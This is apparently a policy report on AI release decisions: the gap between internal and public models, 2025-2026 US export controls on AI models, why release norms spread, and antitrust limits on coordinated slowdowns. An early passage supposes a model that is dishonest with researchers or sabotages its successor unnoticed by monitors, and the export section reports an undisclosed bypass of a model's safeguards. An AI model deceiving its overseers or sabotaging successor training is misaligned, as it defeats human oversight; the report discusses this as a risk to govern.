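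He expects the gap between internal and public models to grow unless the law prevents it. Preparing a model for release takes time that a company could spend on the next one, and each release that threatens jobs may anger voters. The company may also expect to earn far more by reaching a vastly more capable system first than by selling its current models.

The argument is strongest against the fear that Axios's sources described. If researchers cannot trust a model to be honest with them, they have no good reason to let it train the next one. The argument is weaker when the danger comes from users. A company can vet its own staff, but among millions of customers a few will try hard to bypass the safeguards. A model could therefore be safe enough for research and still too risky to sell.

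Patel thinks a company needs all the safeguards required for public release, and more, before a model can build its successor. For example, a monitor that misses a customer making a weapon would probably also miss a model sabotaging its successor. This is plausible for monitoring, but defending against determined customers is partly a separate problem, and solving it would not show that a model was honest.

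Under Patel's rule, a company that could not make a model safe enough for the public would have to stop using it to build the next one. He would welcome the delay. A company that followed the rule on its own could fall behind its competitors, so he wants the rule to apply to the whole industry.

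## Do government limits on AI models repeat the cryptography export rules?

The US government has twice used export law to control AI models. The Biden administration issued a rule on model weights in its last week, in January 2025, but developers never had to follow it. In June 2026, the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using two models, and Anthropic took both offline. Both measures relied on regulations that also govern encryption software.

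### The 2025 rule on model weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) revised the controls on AI chips and added a control on the weights of the most advanced closed models. This would have been the first export control on model weights, according to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*. Developers would have needed a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. According to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025), the requirement applied worldwide and officials would have started from a presumption of refusal.

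The rule did not cover weights that were freely available to the public, as Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* explains. It also exempted any closed model that had taken less computing to train than the most advanced open one (ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*). The restriction on a closed model would therefore have ended once someone published the weights of one that had taken more computing to train. This tied the control only roughly to how soon others could get something similar. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points out that better algorithms and further training can make a model more capable without pushing it over a computing threshold.

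Most of the legal provisions were old. The bureau amended the Export Administration Regulations, which already had a control list, licences, exceptions and an exclusion for published information. The regulations also already covered some foreign products made with American technology, and the bureau adapted this provision to cover models trained abroad on controlled chips. It added a computing threshold for weights, linked that threshold to open models, and created an exception that let companies from favoured countries receive closed weights if they stored them securely.

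The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) cites President Clinton's 1996 order on encryption exports among its legal authorities. This is weak evidence of copying, because the bureau was only repeating a list already at the head of the export regulations. The treatment of published material is more informative. The 1996 rules denied encryption software the usual exclusion for such material, and Daniel Bernstein challenged that denial in court. The 2025 rule kept the exclusion for model weights.

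The Trump administration abandoned the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before developers had to comply. It told enforcement staff to ignore the rule and promised to rescind it formally later. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) said the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. None of these reasons was specifically about model weights, so the administration never said whether it thought weights needed controlling.

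### The events of June 2026

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that asked developers to let the government examine their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft had set the period at 90 days, according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*. Officials would use a classified process to test how well models could hack and decide which ones the order covered. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* explains that officials had until 1 August to design the rest of the procedure.

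Participation was voluntary. The order disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" (quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*). OpenAI said the same week that it would comply (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*).

#### The directive to Anthropic

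On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter requiring it to get a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The requirement covered foreign nationals inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours.

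The letter gave no details of the danger. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government had given only verbal evidence of a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic said the method was narrow and had turned up a few minor, known flaws. It also said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws, and that applying this standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic wanted officials to be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair and transparent process set out in a statute.

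The administration's account came mostly from David Sacks, one of Trump's technology advisers. As *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises it, a trusted partner of both sides, reportedly Amazon, had shown officials the bypass, and Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Sacks said the bypass made a "cyber weapon" usable. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the government's concerns.

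The public evidence favours Anthropic on how serious the bypass was. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reports that Alex Stamos, a Stanford cybersecurity expert who had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research, said "pretty much nobody" in his industry thought the action had a factual basis. But the government never published its own evidence, and its complaint was partly about how Anthropic had behaved, which an export control is an odd way to address.

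Some people suspected a political motive. In February the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to loosen contract terms that barred using its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons (R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*).

#### Approved customers

Two weeks later the government also restricted OpenAI. The company had planned to release GPT-5.6 Sol to everyone, but on 26 June it released the model only to about 20 customers whom the administration had approved. OpenAI said Sol did not cross the company's risk threshold but might still pose unforeseen risks, especially in combination with other tools. It called the limited release temporary and said it did not believe such a process "should become the long-term default".

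That day Lutnick also sent Anthropic a second letter. It exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). It did not mention exemptions for Fable 5. Selected organisations could therefore use Mythos 5 again, although it lacked cybersecurity safeguards, while the public still could not use Fable 5, which had them. The arrangement made some sense as a form of trusted access, because the government knew who the partners were.

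On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the export controls on Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

### The procedure since July

The administration approved a broad launch of GPT-5.6 on 8 July. The voluntary framework was ready by its August deadline, but *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that officials would not disclose what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

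The executive order outlines a process in which a developer shows the government a new model and a group led by the NSA can examine it for up to 30 days. De Mooy finds that the experience with GPT-5.6 left this time limit unclear, since nobody had defined when the 30 days began, what would justify an extension or what happened when they ran out. By August about 100 organisations had been approved for access, but officials had published no criteria for choosing them.

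The Center for American Progress calls this arrangement licensing in all but name, and HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) asks whether it is really voluntary, given what happened to Anthropic. OpenAI had promised to cooperate before the June directive, so fear of a similar order cannot fully explain its cooperation. But it had only agreed to a review. Agreeing to limit a finished product to customers the government had approved went much further, and the directive probably made refusal look riskier.

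The legal threat may be weaker than it looks. According to an analysis in Just Security, courts would quickly block compulsory licensing unless a statute supported it, and the June order did not invoke one. But Joseph Meyer's 1977 letter, which had an equally uncertain legal basis, still helped keep two of Martin Hellman's students from presenting their own papers.

### Comparing the controls

| | Encryption software, 1996 to 1999 | The 2025 rule | The June 2026 directive |
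|---|---|---|---|
| What officials controlled | Source code and working programs | Weights of the most advanced closed models | Two named models, including their use as a service |
| Exemption for published material | In print, but not online | Yes | Unclear, as the public could use Fable 5 but not copy it |
| Treatment as speech | Courts protected source code | Untested | A customer sued a week before the controls ended |
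| Equivalents elsewhere | Strong encryption already available abroad | Threshold rose with open models | Similar open models expected within months |
| Published reasons | Yes, in general terms | Yes, with a threshold | No |

#### Whether using a model is an export

An export of model weights is fairly easy to recognise, because someone abroad ends up with a copy. Fable 5's users sent questions to Anthropic's computers and got answers back, but never received a copy of the weights.

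Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that giving a foreigner access to Fable 5 counts as an export. Export law treats the "release" of controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's country. But in 2016 the Bureau of Industry and Security said that potential access to technology is not in itself a release, and a Fable 5 user never sees the model's weights, design or source code. Mayer Brown adds that in 2009, 2011 and 2014 the bureau advised companies that using software remotely was not an export unless technology or source code changed hands. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that legislators thought the law did not already cover it.

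The government's best reply is probably to point to distillation, which Anthropic had warned about. If enough answers can transfer a model's abilities, remote access might amount to a slow export. The *Harvard Law Review* essay responds with an analogy to software. A skilled person can, with great effort, work out source code from object code, yet the rules do not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

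Rozenshtein suggests another argument, that some individual answers could be controlled technology if they helped someone develop tools for cyberattacks. This fits the danger better, but the letter restricted the models themselves, whatever a user asked them. The letter also relied on a provision about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, which would hardly explain why Canadians needed a licence.

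The government's position is therefore strongest for restricting weights and weakest for restricting ordinary customers, who were most of the people the directive affected. Bernstein's case was easier for officials in one respect, because he wanted to publish the code itself.

#### Publication and free speech

The *Harvard Law Review* essay also suggests that Anthropic might have claimed the exclusion for published software, because Fable 5 was widely available. This is hard to reconcile with the argument about remote access, because if customers never received the model, Anthropic neither exported it to them nor published it.

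Publishing the weights would have given Anthropic a much stronger claim to the exclusion, but it would also have been far more dangerous. Export law restricts developers least when they give up all control, just as it favours scientists who publish everything.

A government that wanted to close this gap would have to stop developers from publishing weights, and it might then face the constitutional argument that Bernstein made. The judges in his case protected source code because programmers write it to explain ideas to each other. That reasoning applies poorly to weights, which nobody writes by hand or can read as an explanation. A court might more readily protect a model's answers, which are ordinary text. The customer who sued over the directive, a company with employees in Canada, argued that Fable 5 and its answers were informational materials. But the statute that protects such materials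 governs economic sanctions, and the Commerce Department had acted under a different statute.

#### How soon others catch up

Export controls on encryption did little to keep it from foreigners who could already download PGP. In June 2026, no open model was as good at hacking as Mythos 5, so restricting access to it could still delay the spread of that ability. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) cites an estimate that open models were only six to nine months behind, and other estimates are shorter. The paper argues that governments should use that time to repair software instead of restricting access.

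The directive gained less time than this gap might suggest. GPT-5.5 stayed on sale throughout and, if Anthropic was right, could find the flaws that had worried officials. For two weeks, the directive also kept defenders from using Mythos 5 to repair their software.

#### Secret reasons

The Commerce Department fairly regularly sends companies private letters requiring a licence to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China, the lawyer Brian Egan explains in Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Those letters concern particular buyers. Egan found the order to Anthropic unprecedented because it covered every foreign national in the world. He also noted that the government had not explained why it chose Anthropic, and urged it to publish guidance on the threat, what would resolve it and whether other models might face the same treatment.

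Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, revealing its legal basis but not the evidence behind it. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

The encryption rules were more open than the current American limits on AI models. De Mooy recalls that the government published the key lengths at which controls applied, so companies could work out their obligations, while officials kept their assessment methods secret. She thinks the government could do the same for AI by naming the capabilities that trigger a review. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* contrasts the classified American threshold with the EU's AI Act, which publicly sets out the EU's powers to demand information and test models.

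The closest precedent from cryptography is the secrecy order that George Davida received in 1978, not an export rule. The order came without explanation and lasted about two months. Anthropic's case ended in less than three weeks, but it affected a product that the company said hundreds of millions of people could use.

### Which lessons from cryptography still apply

The judges in Bernstein objected to encryption licensing because officials had no specific standard, could avoid their own deadline and faced no court review. As far as outsiders can tell, the 2026 procedure for AI models has the same faults. De Mooy proposes a fixed maximum period, after which the developer can release the model unless the government invokes a particular legal power. She also wants written reasons and an appeal to another authority, much as the cryptographers' voluntary plan of 1981 offered.

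Developers may also have to wait as long as cryptographers did for a clear ruling. The government ended the controls on Fable 5 a week after the customer sued, which may leave the court with nothing to decide. Bernstein's case ended similarly, with a change of regulation instead of a final judgment. If officials withdraw a weak order before a judge can reject it, they can still issue another.

The argument that controls are futile applies less well to AI models than to cryptography. Nobody could recall PGP once it had spread, but Anthropic switched off Fable 5 in an evening. Control over a closed model can work, at least until an equivalent appears, which also makes misuse of that control more serious. RUSI and the Stimson Center both warn that foreign governments and companies may turn to open models, many of them Chinese, now that they have seen how suddenly an American model can become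 unavailable.

In 1977, Hellman argued for publication on the grounds that businesses needed strong encryption. Part of his argument still applies, because defenders now need models that can find flaws in their software. But a cipher protects its user without helping anyone break into a computer, whereas Mythos 5 can be used for both defence and attack. For a model like that, his argument supports giving access to vetted defenders, but not to everyone.

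## Why are some release decisions copied and others ignored?

Biologists seldom redacted papers after the H5N1 dispute, though they did redact two on botulinum toxin. A few developers copied OpenAI's 2019 staged release of GPT-2, but hardly anyone did so again for years. Many more developers copied Anthropic's safety framework, and legislators then required such frameworks. In April 2026, OpenAI expanded its trusted access programme only a week after Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview.

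Social scientists have tried to explain such differences in other settings. Sociologists have studied why organisations become alike, political scientists why governments adopt new norms, and economists why many people copy a few early choices.

### Pressure, uncertainty and training

The sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell asked in "The Iron Cage Revisited" (1983) why organisations in the same field become so similar. They named three mechanisms, in a sentence quoted in the forum post *We ask...why there is such startling homogeneity of organizational forms and practices*.

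Coercive pressure comes from "political influence and the problem of legitimacy". An organisation conforms because it depends on someone who expects it to. DiMaggio and Powell had watched this happen at WNET, America's largest public television station, after the Reagan administration cut the government funding it relied on. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity*, the station was under pressure not to upset its critics in Washington.

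When managers cannot tell what works, they copy an organisation that looks successful or respectable. DiMaggio and Powell expected this to happen faster in a field with few visible alternatives. Shared professional training also spreads practices, because people who learned the same standards take them from one employer to the next.

Beckert (2010) points out in *Institutional Isomorphism Revisited* that DiMaggio and Powell did not mean that organisations converge more than they diverge. A decision that nobody copies therefore does not refute their theory, which makes the theory hard to test.

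### Promoters and tipping points

Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, define a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity. They treat the excuses people make as evidence of norms. For example, the United States would not have needed to explain at length why it had to keep using land mines in South Korea if no norm against mines had been forming.

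"International Norm Dynamics and Political Change" divides a norm's life into three stages. First, a few committed promoters, called norm entrepreneurs, try to persuade others, usually with the help of an organisation. If enough important governments agree, the norm reaches a tipping point. Other governments then adopt it quickly, even if their own citizens don't demand it, because they want to be legitimate, to fit in and to be well thought of. Finally, people take the norm for granted and stop arguing about it.

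Finnemore and Sikkink find that a norm rarely starts spreading quickly before about a third of countries have accepted it. Women's suffrage followed this pattern. Twenty countries adopted it in the eight decades up to 1930, and about 48 more did so in the next two decades. Which countries accept a norm also matters. Britain and France both made land mines, so their support for a ban counted for more than that of a country with no mines to give up.

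Finnemore and Sikkink cite research suggesting that norms are more likely to succeed if they are clear and specific, resemble existing norms, or protect vulnerable people from bodily harm whose cause is obvious. Many of the campaigners who fought slavery and won votes for women also campaigned against alcohol, with much less success. But Finnemore and Sikkink acknowledge that nobody has explained why norms reach a tipping point or how to predict when they will, so tipping points are much easier to identify in hindsight.

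### How careful people can copy a mistake

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, showed that people can all make the same choice without any pressure or wish to conform. In their model, people decide one after another. Each has some private evidence and can see what everyone before them chose, but not why.

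Suppose a line of laboratories all have similar results, and each must either publish or withhold its own. The same choice is right for all of them, and before looking at any evidence they think either choice is equally likely to be right. Each laboratory's private judgement is right 70 percent of the time.

1. The first laboratory has only its own judgement, so it chooses correctly with a probability of 0.70.
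2. The second can work out the first one's judgement from its decision. If its own judgement agrees, it does the same. If not, the two judgements cancel out and it tosses a coin.
3. The third looks at both decisions. If they differ, they cancel out, and it is in the same position as the first laboratory was. If they match, it does the same, whatever its own judgement.

The last step is rational, though it may look careless. Suppose the first two laboratories withheld their results and the third privately favours publishing. Given all the evidence, the third should still put the chance that withholding is right at about 57 percent, so it withholds. Its decision gives the fourth laboratory no new information, so the fourth faces the same odds and withholds too. Every later laboratory does the same, a pattern called an informational cascade.

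| First two decisions | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 0.70 × (0.70 + half of 0.30) | 0.595 |
| Both wrong | 0.30 × (0.30 + half of 0.70) | 0.195 |
| One of each | 0.70 × half of 0.30, plus 0.30 × half of 0.70 | 0.210 |

If a pair splits, the process starts again with the next pair, so the eventual outcome depends on the other two rows. The probability that the group settles on the wrong choice is 0.195 ÷ (0.195 + 0.595), or about 25 percent.

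That risk is only slightly lower than the 30 percent risk of error one laboratory would run alone, and it stays close to that level however many others join the line. If 11 laboratories shared their judgements and took a majority vote, they would be wrong about 8 percent of the time. A cascade also starts quickly, with about a 1 in 2,400 chance that none has begun after ten decisions.

A cascade is easy to break because it can rest on only two decisions. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that one piece of public evidence, even if slightly weaker than one private judgement, can make people consult their own evidence again. In one simulation, each of 1,000 people had private judgements that were right 75 percent of the time, and 81 percent of the groups settled on the right choice. That share rose to 86 percent when the groups received one piece of public evidence on average, and to 98 percent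 with ten.

A respected leader can make later decisions worse. If the first person to decide is slightly better informed than the rest, the second copies them, and everyone else learns from only one judgement. Later people would do better if the leader were slightly less well informed than they were, because the second person would then use their own evidence.

The economists' real examples include tonsil removal, which doctors performed on millions of children without support from controlled studies. In 1938, some parts of England removed tonsils at three times the national rate and others at half of it. Investigators could find no cause except differences in medical opinion.

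#### Where laboratories differ

Research laboratories do not meet most of the information cascade model's assumptions. They often know the reasons for each other's decisions. OpenAI, for example, published its reasoning during GPT-2's release. In the model, people who can see their predecessors' evidence eventually correct a mistake. When companies redact the evidence behind their decisions, they bring the field closer to the conditions for a cascade, which *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) describes as "complete blockage of learning".

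The model also assumes that a choice has the same value for everyone and that this value doesn't depend on what others choose. Neither is true of AI companies. Amazon can give away an AI model and still earn money by renting out computers, whereas Anthropic sells access to its models. And once one company publishes an AI model, its competitors prevent less misuse by withholding similar ones.

The calculation also assumes that private judgements are independent. Several AI companies use the same outside testers and hire each other's staff, so they may miss the same problems, which would make a shared error more likely than calculated. The people in the line also each decide once, in a fixed order, about the same thing, whereas AI companies choose when to act and face a somewhat different question with each new model.

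The 25 percent figure means that agreement among many laboratories may be weak evidence that they are right, but it is not an estimate of how often a research field adopts a bad norm.

### Four decisions compared

No government required redaction in biology, and officials denied having recommended it for the botulinum papers. The NSABB promoted redaction, but it had no organisation that could share the missing details and had not defined who should get them. By Finnemore and Sikkink's account, such a vague norm was unlikely to spread. Redaction also conflicted with biologists' shared professional training, which had taught them to publish in full.

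The cascade model also fits, because the board first recommended redaction and then publication, and two opposite decisions leave the next group to rely on its own judgement. The Californian scientists did that when they found a toxin they thought was untreatable. But biologists may have had few other occasions to copy the board. Journals rarely flagged a manuscript as a security risk, so even a strong norm of redaction might have produced few redacted papers.

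Other labs' response to GPT-2's staged release at first looked like imitation under uncertainty. Nobody knew how dangerous language models were, OpenAI was prominent, and AI21 Labs justified the size of its own release by pointing to what others had already published. Then Salesforce released a larger model in full, and OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse. If labs were copying OpenAI only because they were uncertain about the danger, this evidence should have led them to stop.

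OpenAI kept GPT-3's weights private and sold access to the model, though the leading developers should have gone back to publishing their models if the cascade model were the whole explanation. Selling access let OpenAI limit misuse while earning money, whereas a staged release ended with giving the model away. Commercial interests explain better than the cascade model why developers kept withholding models but stopped releasing them in stages.

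Anthropic and METR promoted safety frameworks, and the British government provided a platform for them. When governments brought companies together in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to write a framework, but only three already had one. That is less than a fifth, so the promises came before adoption reached the tipping point of one-third. That figure comes from studies of countries, though, and may not apply to companies. Pressure from governments better explains the sudden jump.

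Imitation probably explains more of the frameworks' content. In 2023 companies had few other examples to copy, and some adopted very similar wording. METR's staff also helped spread the idea by developing it and then comparing the results. Laws requiring frameworks came after the practice was common. These laws may now keep frameworks in place longer than a cascade would, because companies subject to them must have one even if they no longer find Anthropic's example convincing.

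Restricted cyber models were the fastest match but are probably the weakest evidence of copying. OpenAI's vetting programme was older than Anthropic's. OpenAI also relied on its own evidence when it judged its safeguards strong enough to release GPT-5.5 to the public. A lab in a cascade would have followed the others' decisions despite its own evidence.

A common cause explains the timing better than imitation does. Several companies' models became good at hacking within a few months, and all the companies had customers who needed to defend their software. The danger was also easier to demonstrate than GPT-2's had been, since outside experts could confirm that a flaw was real. Google's decision is stronger evidence of imitation, because Google had been a partner in Anthropic's programme before it restricted its own models.

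#### Cost and profit

The cost of copying and the commercial benefit account for all four outcomes fairly well:

| Decision | Cost to a follower | Benefit to a follower |
|---|---|---|
| Redaction in biology | Less credit and no ready way to share the details | Little beyond preventing harm |
| GPT-2's stages | Months of delay while competitors advance | Time to study misuse, but no income from the model once it is free |
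| Safety frameworks | Low, unless the framework stops a product | Trust from governments and customers |
| Restricted cyber models | Vetting and monitoring users | Income from a model that the company cannot yet sell to everyone |

Release decisions seem more likely to be copied when they demand little of those who adopt them. METR's comparison of frameworks supports this explanation, since companies adopted the less demanding elements more widely than those that could stop a product. The 90-day disclosure deadline for software flaws also fits, since most of the burden falls on the vendor rather than the researcher who adopts the deadline.

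The sacrifice a norm requires does not fully explain whether people adopt it. In 1940 and 1941, scientists and journals accepted publication delays that lost them credit and earned them no money, because the war gave them all the same strong reason at the same time. People may therefore adopt a demanding norm if they all see the danger, but an easy or profitable one can spread without such agreement.

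No single theory explains all four decisions. The best explanation seems to be that a prominent example, along with some government pressure, draws attention to an option, and that cost and commercial benefit largely determine which parts of it others keep.

#### Few cases, and famous ones

This comparison is weak evidence because it has almost as many possible explanations as cases, and anyone who already knows the outcomes can make most of the explanations fit. The cases are also not independent. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei both signed OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2 and were both at Anthropic when it withheld Mythos Preview, so similar decisions may partly reflect the views of the same people.

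All four decisions are well known, which introduces another bias. If a scientist withholds a result and nobody hears of it, nobody can copy or study the decision. Famous cases therefore probably make release decisions look more influential than they usually are. A better test would start with every paper or model that raised a similar concern, including obscure ones, and check which developers and editors knew of the earlier decision. Researchers could also predict, before others respond to a new decision, which parts of it they will adopt.

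### What competitors may agree on

The influenza researchers of 2012 could openly agree to pause their experiments because they were not selling anything. Companies have less freedom because American antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree on restraints that unreasonably limit competition. Each company can still decide for itself to slow down, even if it is imitating a competitor.

Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that the risk of antitrust scrutiny may discourage AI companies from testing models together and sharing information, even when this would clearly do good. Antitrust law can therefore push companies towards the conditions of the cascade model, in which people watch each other's decisions but do not pool their evidence.

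#### The September lawsuit

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay urging AI companies to slow down together and put more effort into safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four people who paid for the companies' chatbots sued all four companies in a federal court in California, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of subscribers.

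According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the subscribers argue that the companies agreed to progress more slowly than they would have under competition, which would reduce the value of a subscription. The subscribers object that the companies chose to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability" (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*), but they do not object to a company slowing down on its own.

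The hardest part of the subscribers' case may be proving that there was an agreement. Similar decisions are not enough, because four executives can support the same idea without promising each other anything. The subscribers also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several AI companies described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. This helps them argue that the companies would not have slowed down independently. But that pressure is also the best reason for wanting an agreement, and the employees were asking governments to support a worldwide effort, not announcing a private deal.

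If the subscribers can prove an agreement, safety may be a poor defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court refused to let engineers justify a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids endangered the public.

The lawsuit could also affect promises that depend on competitors. Anthropic's framework, for example, commits it to stronger safeguards if other companies adopt them too. Such a promise can achieve some of what an agreement would without private negotiation. If a court accepted that public statements and replies could amount to an agreement, companies might become more cautious about making such promises.

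#### Whether to grant an exemption

Amodei had anticipated the legal problem. He wanted the government to mediate talks between companies or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law. Within days, OpenAI was working on safety measures with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). Gold's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026) reported that senators had already tried to add an AI antitrust exemption to a defence bill.

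Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), doubted that companies were sincere in asking for regulation while also seeking permission to agree on limits to development, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. By October the Trump administration was calling the companies' request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep out competitors. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes that request as a broad exemption covering a coordinated slowdown, which goes well beyond the narrow waiver in Amodei's essay.

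Critics outside the government were just as harsh. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse and proposes another structure for safety talks until Washington provides real leadership.

In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts whether an agreement to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities needed special protection. One answer it offered them was that no exemption is needed, because existing antitrust principles can recognise genuine, narrowly tailored cooperation. Evan Miller, a lawyer at V&E, takes a similar view of joint safety work in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, arguing that companies already have several lawful ways to cooperate, with different degrees of protection and oversight.

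The FTC and the Justice Department are updating their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which they last issued in 2000, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, has asked that the new guidelines include safe harbours, or defined kinds of cooperation on AI safety and cybersecurity that the agencies would not challenge.

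Clear guidance would probably be enough for companies that want to share test results or warn each other about a dangerous flaw. Those activities can improve safety without limiting what any company sells. But an agreement to delay models directly restricts what customers can buy. The agencies' guidelines also do not bind the courts, so subscribers could still sue.

A law requiring every developer to delay certain models would avoid the problem, because the companies would be obeying a rule rather than making a private agreement. It would also remove the fear of falling behind domestic competitors, which Anthropic gave as a reason for dropping its promise to pause. The subscribers say they do not object to companies asking Congress for regulation.
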